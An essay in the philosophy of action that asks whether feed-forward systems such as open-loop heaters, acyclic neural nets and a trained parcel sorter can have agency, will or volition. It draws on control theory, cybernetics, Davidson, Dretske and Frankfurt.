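# Whether feed-forward systems can have will, volition or agency

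## What do "feed-forward", "agency" and "will" mean?

In a feed-forward system, signals run from input to output, and no output returns to influence the earlier parts. A heater that runs at whatever power its dial sets is a feed-forward system, and so are many artificial neural networks. Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to just being moved by outside forces or reacting to them. Whether a feed-forward system could have agency is a question for the philosophy of action, which studies what separates the things people do from the things that happen to them. The question is whether something that only turns inputs into outputs, and gets nothing back from the results, can do things in the sense that a person does, and whether it can try, want or make up its mind.

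The human case alone cannot show whether will, volition or agency requires feedback. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain uses signals from the eyes and muscles to correct the movement on the way, which helps explain why many people's first answer is that feed-forward systems cannot have these capacities. But people also have memories, living bodies and some picture of themselves, and the capacity to act could depend on any of these features. The question also matters in practice, because a language model computes each next piece of text in a single pass from input to output.

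### Three senses of "feed-forward"

Engineers use "feed-forward" to describe a kind of control in which "the control acts independently of the system state", according to Bechhoefer's *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on control theory for physicists. The controller issues a command and does not adjust it in response to measurements of the result. Engineers also call this open-loop control. Another textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, similarly defines it as control that does not use a measurement of the output it controls. The controller may still use other measurements. The operators of a power station know roughly how demand for electricity rises and falls over a day, so they can signal the boiler to raise more steam before demand increases. Some engineers use "feed-forward" only for a narrower case, in which a sensor detects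 an incoming disturbance and the controller compensates before it affects the system.

People who study networks use "feed-forward" to describe wiring. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated neurons as switches that either fire or do not. They called a net cyclic if it contains a chain of neurons, each connecting to the next, that ends where it began. They called nets with no such chain nets "without circles", now usually called acyclic. This definition covers only the connections inside the net, not what happens to the output afterwards.

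*Feedforward, I. A. Richards, Cybernetics and Marshall McLuhan* (Logan, 2015) traces the word to a talk that Richards, a literary critic, gave in 1951 at one of the Macy conferences, where the founders of cybernetics developed their science of control and communication. Richards used it to mean anticipation. For example, a speaker who wants an audience to follow a story about a baseball player feeds the context forward by first explaining, if need be, how the game works. Richards thought feedforward was at least as important as feedback in some cases, and "certainly as circular". He later described it as the necessary condition of feedback, presumably because a result can confirm or disappoint only someone who expected something. A creature that anticipates in this way already has expectations and goals, so a feed-forward system in Richards's sense would be an agent almost by definition.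 The rest of this report uses the word only in its engineering and network senses.

### A heater with and without feedback

Take a room on a day when it is 5 °C outside. Each kilowatt of heating raises the room 2 °C above that, so with P kilowatts the temperature T settles at

T = 5 + 2P.

The owner wants the room at 20 °C, which takes 15 degrees of warming. Each kilowatt warms the room by 2 degrees, so a feed-forward heater only has to divide 15 by 2 to get 7.5 kW. It supplies that much power, and the room settles at exactly 20 °C.

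Then someone opens a window, and each kilowatt adds only 1.6 °C. The heater still supplies 7.5 kW, so the room settles at 5 + 1.6 × 7.5 = 17 °C. The effect of each kilowatt has fallen by a fifth, and so has the total warming, from 15 degrees to 12. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes this as a general feature of open-loop control in its simple linear model, where a percentage error in the assumed strength of the equipment causes the same percentage error in the result.

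Now add feedback, the return of information about a system's output or its effects to adjust what the system does next. A thermometer measures the room, and for every degree below 20 the heater supplies 5 kW more:

P = 7.5 + 5 × (20 − T).

With the window open, T = 5 + 1.6P as before. Combining the two equations gives 9T = 177, so the room settles at about 19.7 °C, with the heater running at about 9.2 kW. Feedback has cut the shortfall from three degrees to a third of a degree. It cannot remove the shortfall completely, because the heater only supplies extra power while there is a shortfall. At exactly 20 °C the heater would drop back to 7.5 kW and the room would cool again. The usual fix is to add a term that grows for as long as an error lasts. To calculate that term, the controller has to add up past errors, so it needs a memory.

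The textbook makes the same comparison for a car's cruise control. With the throttle fixed for 65 miles per hour, a one per cent hill slows the car to 60. With a controller that opens the throttle ten degrees for every mile per hour of error, the hill slows it by about a twentieth of a mile per hour. But this controller has no advance throttle setting and responds only to error, so on a level road the car runs at about 64.4, while the open-loop car runs at exactly 65.

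A feed-forward design can beat a feedback design when the world matches its assumptions. It is often faster, since feedback must wait for something to go wrong, and feed-forward cannot cause the runaway squeal of a loudspeaker feeding its own microphone. Bechhoefer writes that the major reason to use feedback, and some would say the only one, is to compensate for disturbances and behaviour that the designer does not know about. This matters for anyone who bases agency on feedback, because with the window shut, the two heaters both supply 7.5 kW and hold the room at 20 °C. They differ only in what would happen if the window opened.

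Better sensors do not necessarily close the gap. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* describes a thermostat with an outdoor thermometer, which can start the heating before a cold spell reaches the room. But if somebody has just lit the oven, the room overheats, because the outdoor thermometer does not detect the oven's heat. The entry also claims that such errors accumulate and eventually destroy the system, which is too strong as a general rule. The room with the open window stays three degrees too cold but gets no colder. Errors do accumulate for a ship with a locked rudder in a crosscurrent, which drifts further off course every hour.

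### No loop, no memory, no self-model

The heater without a thermometer lacks four properties that arguments about agency often conflate. It has no feedback loop through the world, because the room's temperature doesn't affect what it does. It also has no internal loop, no memory and no representation of itself. Each of these properties can occur without some of the others.

A system can have a feedback loop through the world without having one inside. The cruise controller in the textbook only multiplies the present speed error by ten, so it is a stateless map, meaning that its output depends only on its present input. But the throttle changes the speed, and the speedometer sends the new speed back to the controller, so the car and controller together form a loop. A lawn sprinkler on a clockwork timer is the reverse case. The clock regulates its own rate by feedback, but the sprinkler receives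 no information about the lawn, so it waters the grass even in the rain.

Memory is the property people most readily confuse with loops. An acyclic network can have a short memory by delaying signals. Kleene draws the simplest case in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum on work he did in 1951. Neuron N excites a second neuron, which excites a third, Q, and each connection takes one time step. Q therefore fires now if and only if N fired two steps ago. A longer chain extends the memory further back, and a neuron that receives signals from several points along the chain responds to several past moments together.

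McCulloch and Pitts used such delays to model an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin briefly can leave a feeling of warmth, while a longer touch feels only cold. In their net, the "cold" neuron fires if the skin's cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. A one-step touch of cold therefore sets off "heat" and never "cold". With a longer touch, "cold" fires with no warmth before it. The net has no cycles, yet its response depends on how long the touch lasted.

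Kleene worked out what nets without cycles can detect. Two input neurons have 64 possible firing histories over three time steps. For any set of these histories that excludes total silence, he showed how to build a net without cycles in which one neuron fires, two steps later, exactly when one of the histories in the set has occurred. But an input leaves no trace once it has passed the end of the longest chain, so such a net cannot register that something happened at some point in the past, however long ago. A neuron that excites itself can, because it keeps firing after a single input. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that in nets with cycles, "reference to time past becomes indefinite".

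The synfire chain is a biological version of the delay chain, in which each group of neurons activates the next. *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* describes each step as taking a single synaptic delay, and cites recordings of such precisely timed sequences from the brains of singing birds. *Conditions for replay of neuronal assemblies* reports that, in models, a chain with enough forward connections can pass a pulse along indefinitely, though backward connections make it more stable.

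*Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* distinguishes knowledge that learning has stored in the strengths of a network's connections from memory in its moment-to-moment activity. The article holds that memory in activity needs lateral or feedback connections, as in a recurrent network, where activity at each step depends on activity at the step before. That is right for memory without a time limit, but delay chains can hold memory for short spans without such connections. Stored connection strengths do not give a network memory in the sense that matters here, because a network with fixed strengths can be the product of years of training and still give the same answer to the same input every time, whatever came just before.

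A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own body, states or behaviour, which it uses to control itself. Feedback does not seem to require one. In a toilet tank, for example, a floating ball opens a valve as it sinks with the water and shuts it as it rises. Bechhoefer says that every controller's design implies a model of the thing it controls, even if nobody writes the model down, and the heater's 7.5 kW does rest on an assumption about the room. But that assumption is part of the designer's model of the room, so it does not give the heater a model of itself.

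| Property | What it means | A system with this property | What that system has all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal loop | No path inside the system leads back to an earlier part | McCulloch and Pitts's net for heat and cold | A memory of three time steps |
| No loop through the world | The effects of its outputs do not come back to it as inputs | A sprinkler on a clockwork timer | Feedback inside the clock |
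| No memory | Its output depends only on its present input | The cruise controller that multiplies the speed error by ten | A loop through the world, by way of the speedometer |
| No self-model | Nothing in it represents the system itself | The float valve in a toilet tank | A loop through the world, by way of the water level |

### Agency, volition and will

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that acts on something else, as acid acts on metal, the moon acts on the tides, and either kind of heater acts on a room. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and notes that "agency" most often refers to intentional action, which is action done for a reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes a movement an intentional action. Some also attribute a minimal agency to organisms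 as simple as bacteria, which regulate their interactions with their surroundings and maintain themselves without, as far as anyone can tell, representing any goal. A system might therefore qualify as an agent under one definition but not another.

A volition is an act of willing. Some philosophers hold that every bodily action originates in one, so that a person who raises her arm wills it to go up before or as it does. Psychologists often use "volition" more broadly, for the whole process of settling on a course of action and committing to it. In this report, "will" means the capacity to decide on a course of action and hold to it, which a person has even when asleep. A volition, by contrast, is an event and may last only a moment. Someone who resolves on Sunday to give up smoking, and on Wednesday turns down a cigarette she badly wants, shows a will on both days.

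Deciding and holding to a decision can occur separately. The heater with a thermometer does something that resembles holding to a decision, since it returns the room to 20 °C after every disturbance, but its owner chose that temperature. Adding feedback to a feed-forward system therefore does not by itself supply anything that looks like a decision. An argument that feedback is necessary for a will may still be sound, even if feedback is far from sufficient.

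Two further terms refer to experiences. The sense of effort is the experience of exerting oneself, as in carrying a heavy suitcase or working through a long division. The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who produces an action and its effects. Lifting a finger normally brings a sense of agency with hardly any sense of effort. Neither experience proves that a person is doing what they seem to themselves to be doing. A passenger who presses a disconnected "close door" button in a lift may feel that he shut the doors. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected evidence of such mismatches, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the common reply that they are compatible with intentions ordinarily causing actions. Action can probably also occur without these experiences, so a system with no experiences at all might still act, though showing this would need a separate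 argument.

Having a will is also different from having free will. Free will is, roughly, control over one's choices that would make one responsible for them, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has it in a world where earlier causes fix every event. Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction in 1971. He argued that many creatures act on their desires, but only persons care which of their desires move them. A drinker may want a drink and also want not to be controlled by that desire. If he gives in every time, it would be odd to say that he has no will, since he decides and struggles, but one could say that his will is not free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise lists free agency among the more refined kinds of agency, above the plain capacity to act.

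People doubt that a stateless map could choose freely because it always gives the same output for the same input. That doubt may be fair, but it applies to any deterministic system, including one with many loops. Adding a random-number generator to the heater would make its output unpredictable, but the heater would be no closer to deciding how warm the room should be.

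## What makes a movement an action?

A sleeper's arm may go up when someone tickles him, just as it would if he raised it, but he has not raised it. Wittgenstein asked what is left over when one subtracts the fact that an arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it. The most widely accepted answer is that the movement has different causes. When a person raises her arm, her own desires, beliefs and intentions make it go up, and the sleeper's do not. This answer allows that feed-forward systems might act, because the causes of a movement come before any result that could feed back.

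### Reasons as causes

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers from 1963 onwards, Davidson (2001) describes a man who flips a switch. This turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Because the man wanted the light on, what he did is intentional under the description "turning on the light", but not under "alerting the prowler". Davidson concludes that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description.

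Elizabeth Anscombe had defended a similar view in 1957, and philosophers now call it the standard conception of action. It also closely links acting intentionally with acting for a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers count four actions in the switch example, but they too hold that the unintended actions derive from an intended one.

Mistakes can therefore be actions. If I tip out my cup believing that it holds tea, and it holds coffee, I have spilled the coffee, because I meant to tip out whatever was in the cup. If you jog my hand and the coffee spills, I have not acted. An agent can also do something intentionally without knowing whether it has succeeded. Davidson mentions a man who is making ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making all ten intentionally, although he knows only that he is trying to. He can see and feel his hand, so he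 is hardly a feed-forward system, but he gets no feedback from the tenth sheet.

The standard theory of action adds to the standard conception an account of what makes an action intentional, which is that the right mental states must cause the movement in the right way. In Davidson's original version, these states are a "pro attitude", such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates why the theory must include causation with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there, but he also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of states would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, the natural explanation is that the first pair caused him to go and the second did not.

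The agent doesn't have to think about any of this. A cook can add sage to improve a stew without reasoning about it, as long as he has attitudes from which he could have concluded that adding sage was a good idea. Most philosophers now add intentions to the list of causes, because wanting to do something does not settle whether one will do it. Someone can want clean teeth and know that this requires a trip to the dentist, but still not set off until she intends to go. In this later version, desire and belief produce an intention, which produces the movement.

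### The climber and the nephew

The phrase "in the right way" has been the most troublesome part of the theory. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally, and arguably he did not act at all.

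In Roderick Chisholm's example, a nephew means to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew acts, since he is driving the car, and his intention to kill his uncle helps cause the death, but he does not kill him intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. The deviation occurs between the mental states and the movement in basic deviance, as with the climber, and between the movement and its further effects in non-basic deviance, as with the nephew.

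One proposed remedy is to require that events follow the agent's plan. The nephew did not plan to hit a stranger on the road, so the theory would no longer count the killing as intentional. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, objects that no plan covers every detail and that hardly anything happens exactly as planned. The plan itself does not determine which unplanned details are harmless. Keil seems right to me about precision, though the ordinary idea of doing something intentionally may be no more precise than "roughly as planned".

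Alvin Goldman proposed that philosophers need only say that wants and beliefs cause actions in a characteristic way, and that neurophysiologists can find out what that way is. Keil replies that no physical property separates normal causal chains from deviant ones, just as none separates a medicine's side effects from its intended effects. Scientists would first need someone to tell them which cases count as deviant. Alfred Mele responds to the climber case by describing possible agents whose motor systems shut down when anything interferes with the normal process, so that an attack of nerves could never open their hands. He leaves open whether human beings are built like this.

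Others have tried to rule out interference from nervousness. Myles Brand required the mental cause to come immediately before the bodily process that produces the movement. Keil thinks this excludes too much, since there is normally some gap between a mental state and a movement. It also doesn't address the nephew's case, where the causal chain goes wrong on the road. John Searle required the intention to remain effective throughout, but a gunman has no influence on a bullet once he has fired it.

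Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for mental states to cause a movement. He thought a full account would amount to a strict law connecting mental states with movements, and he argued that there are no such laws. The remaining proposals, including Harry Frankfurt's account of guidance, make the right way depend on the agent's sensitivity to what is happening during the movement. Only these proposals might exclude feed-forward systems, and the next section discusses them.

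### Applying the theory to a parcel sorter

Suppose a camera photographs each parcel on a conveyor belt. A trained network without cycles processes the photograph, and an arm pushes the parcel into the left chute if it has a "fragile" label and into the right chute if it does not. The parcel then drops out of sight. Nothing tells the network where it went, and the strengths of the network's connections no longer change. The sorter has no internal loop, no loop through the world, no memory and no self-model. To count one of its pushes as an intentional action, the standard theory requires that

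1. the sorter has a pro attitude towards actions of some kind, such as putting fragile parcels in the left chute;
2. it believes that this push is an action of that kind;
3. these states cause the push, in later versions by way of an intention;
4. they cause it in the right way.

The sorter seems to meet the third condition easily if it has the states at all, since activity in the earlier parts of the network causes the arm to move. The fourth is no harder for the sorter to meet than for a person. Each layer of the network acts directly on the next, which satisfies Brand's requirement about as well as it could be satisfied. In a deviant case, the state that normally sends the arm left might overheat a chip, and the heat might short-circuit the motor, which happens to jerk the arm left. A technician could easily recognise this as a fault, because the machine's design specifies the normal route.

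The first condition does not require a desire to come and go. Davidson counts lifelong character traits as pro attitudes, as well as sudden fancies, so a permanent preference built into the connections would fit his wording. The belief requirement is harder to meet. A state that occurs whenever the picture contains a "fragile" label would give the sorter, at most, a belief about the parcel. The theory also needs a belief that the push will put the parcel in the proper chute. The wiring may contain this only as an assumption, as the heater's 7.5 kW contained its designer's assumption about the room.

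Davidson points out that someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. A stateless map cannot have an intention like this, because the intention has to last. The map would need memory but not a loop, since a chain of delays could hold such a state for a few steps. The lack of memory may not be a serious obstacle to acting, though. Davidson also observes that people do many things intentionally without having formed an intention beforehand, so on his account the sorter's lack of memory would prevent it from planning but not from acting.

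Davidson also requires that an agent know what it is doing under some description. The man with the carbon paper knows that he is trying to make ten copies. An agent might need some representation of itself to have this knowledge, and a later section considers whether agents need one. Feedback is not obviously necessary, since one can know what one is trying to do without learning the result.

As worded, then, the theory requires mental states and causes, but not a feedback loop. Whether the sorter acts depends on whether it has beliefs and desires, which philosophers disagree about.

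### Two views of what it takes to have a belief

Daniel Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On this view, whether the system really has them depends only on whether such predictions succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who takes this view has no obvious reason to deny mental states and intentional agency to artificial systems. Being feed-forward would not in itself disqualify a system from having them.

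A lack of feedback can still make the stance less useful. If both heaters from the previous section wanted the room to be at 20 °C, we would expect both to supply more heat when someone opens a window, but only the one with a thermometer does. We could say instead that the feed-forward heater only wants to supply 7.5 kW, but that tells us nothing we couldn't read off the dial. The stance works better for the sorter, because "it wants fragile parcels on the left" correctly predicts what it will do with thousands of different photographs. But if the left chute jams, the sorter will keep pushing parcels into the jam, which we wouldn't expect of something that wanted them to arrive. On Dennett's view, then, a system can have desires without feedback, but the descriptions that make the stance worthwhile will often fit such a system poorly.

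Most supporters of the standard theory are realists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has inner states with the right contents, however well the intentional stance predicts what it does. People readily see purposes where there are none, even in moving shapes on a screen, so successful prediction may seem too easy a test. Realists disagree about what the right states are. Davidson argued in 1982 that only creatures with language have them. Others attribute beliefs to animals whenever this best explains what the animals do. Even then, it can be hard to tell a desire, which represents what is desired, from a drive, which need not represent anything.

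Anscombe and Davidson also stressed that an agent must be able to combine its attitudes, using them together as premises. A person can want something and know how to get it, yet fail to connect the two. In a network without cycles, two inner states can jointly produce a third, so the absence of a loop does not rule out combination. Whether such a step is an inference depends on whether the states' contents make it reasonable, and therefore on what gives the states their contents.

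### Triggers, structures and training

In Fred Dretske's theory, learning has that role. The theory starts from a distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Dretske illustrates with a computer mouse in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect and not another. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the example of a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 °F triggers the heating, but it turns on the heating and not the washing machine because somebody wired the thermostat that way.

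Dretske holds that reasons are structuring causes. Biology can explain what triggered a movement, and reasons explain why that trigger leads to that movement. In an example that Stich describes, a rat is in a box where pressing a bar yields food only when a light is on. The rat has an inner state that occurs when the light is on. At first this state has no influence on bar-pressing, but over many rewarded trials it comes to cause pressing. It gained this control because it indicated that the light was on, so on Dretske's view it now has the function of indicating this. Something with a function can fail at it, so the state can now misrepresent. It has become a belief, or at least something on the way to one. The desire is the rat's tendency to form such a connection when pressing results in food.

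A system that is trained and then frozen fits half of this account rather well. Training is a feedback process that uses information about the network's outputs to adjust its connections. If one of the sorter's inner states came to move the arm because it indicated "fragile" labels, it acquired its control in the way Dretske requires. Freezing the connections does not undo that history. The theory requires the feedback that gave the state its content, but no further feedback while the sorter is running. The heater differs because its setting reflects its owner's reasons and no learning of its own.

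Desires are more of a problem. If a desire is a tendency to form new connections, then a frozen system, which can no longer form any, has no desires. Taken literally, the theory would give the sorter beliefs but no desires, and the standard theory requires both. A defender could say that the sorter's desires shaped its connections during training, and that structuring causes always lie in the past. But it would be strange if the sorter acted today on desires that it lost when its engineers stopped training it. I think this counts more against defining desire by learning than against frozen systems, since a person who lost the ability to learn would presumably still want to eat.

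How the system learned may matter as well. In supervised learning, a system adjusts towards correct answers that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out, and rewards strengthen whatever led to them. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria, because they learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. He nevertheless counts only the second kind as agents, even in a minimal sense that doesn't require planning or reflection. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for, and it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs. The sorter would fail this test if it had learned from labelled photographs. A frozen game-playing network that had learned from wins and losses could pass it, even without memory or internal loops, because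 each of its moves changes the position it sees next.

Critics doubt that the history Dretske appeals to can explain behaviour. Ludwig asks us to imagine someone who has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain what he does by his reasons, although he has no past in which he could have learned anything. Ludwig also points out that no belief has a fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. A history in which one state came to cause one movement cannot account for all of these responses.

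His deepest objection concerns timing. An inner state already causes the movement by the time it acquires the function of indicating something, so that function cannot explain why it causes the movement. The explanation is what the state indicated earlier, before it counted as a belief. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a related and widespread complaint that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when critics wanted to know what the state's content contributes on each occasion. If these objections succeed, what matters is how the sorter's states work now, not how training produced them.

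### Does the theory leave out the agent?

Some philosophers think the standard theory fails for people too. It describes desires causing intentions and intentions causing movements, but they say that nobody in this description does anything. David Velleman stated the objection precisely in 1992. A person can disown the very desires that move her, like the reluctant drinker in the previous section. Since this seems possible for any desire, Velleman argued, causation by desires is not enough for the agent to take part. He looked for an attitude that the agent cannot disown and that could therefore play the agent's role, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Others have concluded that agents must cause their actions directly, or by uncaused acts of will, which a later section examines.

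According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele replies that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. The agent in human action is the human being. Someone who gives in to a craving she disowns does take part in what she does, though in a defective way, and the theory was only meant to explain what it is to act intentionally, not self-control or acting wholeheartedly. This seems to me a good answer to Velleman. If it works for people, then nobody needs to find a small agent inside the sorter either, and the only candidate for the agent is the whole machine.

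But Mele can point to the human being because nobody doubts that human beings act. Whether the sorter acts is in dispute, so his reply removes an objection but gives no positive reason to call the machine an agent. Adding feedback would not answer Velleman's worry either. A sensor in the left chute would be one more cause of the sorter's movements, and anyone who found no agent among the earlier causes would have the same difficulty with the sensor.

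## Does acting for a purpose require feedback?

The standard theory of action distinguishes actions from other movements by what caused them. Another tradition distinguishes them by what happens during the movement, and by whether the system would correct it if it went wrong. Its most famous early statement is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The device had to forecast where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived, because nobody could steer the shell after it was fired.

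### Snakes, torpedoes and stones

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify an object's behaviour only by what goes into it and what comes out. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its own behaviour is not purposeful because its hands are not moving towards any final position.

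They then divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. In what they call teleological behaviour, the remaining distance from the goal keeps correcting the movement. In the other kind, no signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is happening. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eyes to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. Someone can also set a machine to hit a luminous object even if the machine cannot detect light.

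The classification therefore allows for purposeful behaviour without feedback. Yet shortly before they mention the snake, the three write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because signals from the goal must direct it at some time. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they use "feedback" both for the signal from the goal that purposeful behaviour needs to start and for the signals that keep adjusting teleological behaviour. This reading fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but it fits the machine less well, unless signals to whoever aimed the machine also count. It also uses the word loosely, since the snake learns nothing about the results of its own behaviour from seeing the frog. A feed-forward system can receive such a signal. The parcel sorter from the previous section gets one from its camera before every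 push, so its pushes could be purposeful on the 1943 classification, though not teleological.

Rosenblueth and colleagues count throwing a stone at a moving target as feedback behaviour. They consider it more demanding than a cat chasing a mouse, because the cat has to predict only the mouse's path, while the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Calling the throw feedback behaviour is also odd, because nobody can correct a stone in flight. Presumably they meant that the thrower watches the target and adjusts her aim until she lets go.

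### The compass needle

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper. Some of his objections were about wording. The paper defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a static object would then show behaviour whenever other things moved around it.

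His example of a compass needle was harder to dismiss. If someone knocks the needle, it swings back towards north, so its movements have a final condition. The movements also affect what the needle does next, since the pull on it changes as it turns. Few people would say the needle is trying to point north.

Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded this point. They classed the needle's behaviour as passive, but thought it desirable to call its return to north purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. Nahas notes that they therefore had to revise their 1943 scheme, in which only active behaviour could be purposeful. They still denied that a machine's purpose had to be its designer's, since a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people although its designer intended no such thing. Gary Cziko's *The Things We Do* quotes another of their examples, in which a car driven by either a human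 being or a mechanism chases a man. They considered the chase purposeful in both cases because the observable behaviour is the same.

Taylor then offered his own account, in which behaviour is purposeful if the thing that behaves desires some future state and believes that its behaviour will bring that state about. The belief can be tacit. If a chair collapses under someone, he had believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. This desire and belief are nearly the same two states that Davidson later put into the standard theory, and neither is a feedback loop.

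Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), considers the compass needle a misleading example. The external magnetic field fully determines where the needle comes to rest. A feedback mechanism, by contrast, compares the signal it receives with an internal reference value, so the same signal can have different effects. In a room at 20 °C, a thermostat set to 18 leaves the heating off, and one set to 22 turns it on. This distinction excludes the compass but not the thermostat, although the user chooses the thermostat's setting.

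### The empty mousehole

Someone who feels around in a drawer for matches has a goal even if the drawer is empty. The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object, but here there are no matches to relate to or to send signals. Later theorists looked for goals in patterns of behaviour. According to *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024), they required behaviour to be both plastic and persistent. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, as when a falcon reaches its prey from anywhere in a field. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances on the way, as when the falcon changes course because its prey dodges.

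These are patterns of success, but plenty of goal-directed behaviour fails. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves described a machine that overcorrects, swinging further past its target each time until it misses. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

In 1963, Israel Scheffler asked what makes a cat crouching at an empty mousehole directed at catching a mouse rather than, say, a bird. The crouching fits either goal. One reply is that the cat would go after a mouse if one came out, but it would presumably go after a bird too, so this does not settle what it is waiting for. Saying that the cat intends to catch a mouse would explain the goal by an intention, when these theorists wanted to explain goals without mentioning mental states. Tugby argues that it is hard to find a version of the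 reply that avoids counterexamples without becoming circular or trivial.

Von Glasersfeld's reference value gives a better answer, at least for machines. If the goal is a setting inside the system, the system can have the goal without ever reaching it. A thermostat set to 25 °C in a draughty barn has that goal even if the barn never gets above 15 °C. But if the stored setting gives the system its goal, the feedback loop is not essential, because a feed-forward heater could store the same setting.

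The opposite objection is that too many things count as agents under feedback accounts. Thermostats are plastic and persistent within their range, yet few people would call them agents. Supporters can accept the thermostat as a very simple case, much as Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the compass, or they can say that an agent needs more than feedback, so the thermostat is not a counterexample.

### The coasting driver

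In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when an independent mechanism would adjust it if something pushed it off course. A squeezed spring pushes back, but the squeeze explains the push, so the spring presumably does not qualify. Purposive behaviour is not always action. A person's pupils usefully widen as the light fades, but the person does not widen them. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action only if it is guided by the agent, rather than by a mechanism that cannot be identified with the agent. On this account, a thermostat's behaviour would be purposive, but the thermostat would not be an agent unless its mechanism's adjustments count as its own guidance.

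It is hard to say what makes a creature active in its own movements, but Frankfurt did not think it takes any advanced mental ability. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, quotes his claim that spiders can be active or passive in their movements, and that the contrast is the same as in people. A spider directs its legs when it walks across a table, but not when someone pulls them with a thread. If Frankfurt is right, an account of action cannot rely on anything spiders lack, which probably includes deliberation and any elaborate picture of oneself.

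Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends the idea of guidance, which he describes as a passive form of control, and quotes Frankfurt's best-known example. A driver coasting downhill is satisfied with his car's speed and direction, and never brakes or turns the wheel. The car still moves under his guidance, because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively.

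The driver makes no corrections, but he is watching the road. If he fell asleep, he would no longer be ready to intervene, even if the car kept rolling gently. So Frankfurt's account requires feedback in the sense that information about the movement must reach the agent, even if the agent never has to use it. Of the two heaters in the first section, only the one with a thermometer can intervene in this way.

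### Can feedback exclude deviant causes?

Di Nucci observes that the usual examples of deviant causal chains all involve a loss of control. Suppose nerves loosen the grip of Davidson's climber, but he feels his hands slipping, could easily tighten them again, and chooses not to. He then seems to let the man he is holding fall intentionally. His nerves still started the slipping, but now he has control over it.

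Some defenders of the standard theory have tried to build such control into the causal chain. Fred Adams and Alfred Mele (1989) proposed that an intention functions like the target in a control system. The intention starts the movement, feedback about the movement is compared with the plan, and the intention sustains or corrects the movement until the agent has carried out the plan. By contrast, the original climber's desire to be rid of the weight brings on the attack of nerves but has no further control over his hands.

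John Bishop's *Natural Agency*, also from 1989, adds the condition that any feedback must return to the agent's own central mental processes and not to someone else's. This excludes a case in which a scientist detects a patient's intention to raise her arm, stimulates her nerves so that the arm goes up, and checks throughout that it is following her plan. The movement matches her intention, but the scientist controls it.

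Di Nucci thinks the need for control counts against the standard theory altogether. He argues that if an action requires control, its causal history alone cannot make it an action. He concedes that a causal theory might still accommodate our intuitions about control, but argues that the attempts he examines fail. Adams and Mele's proposal is one way a causal theory might do this, since an intention that keeps correcting a movement is one of the movement's causes.

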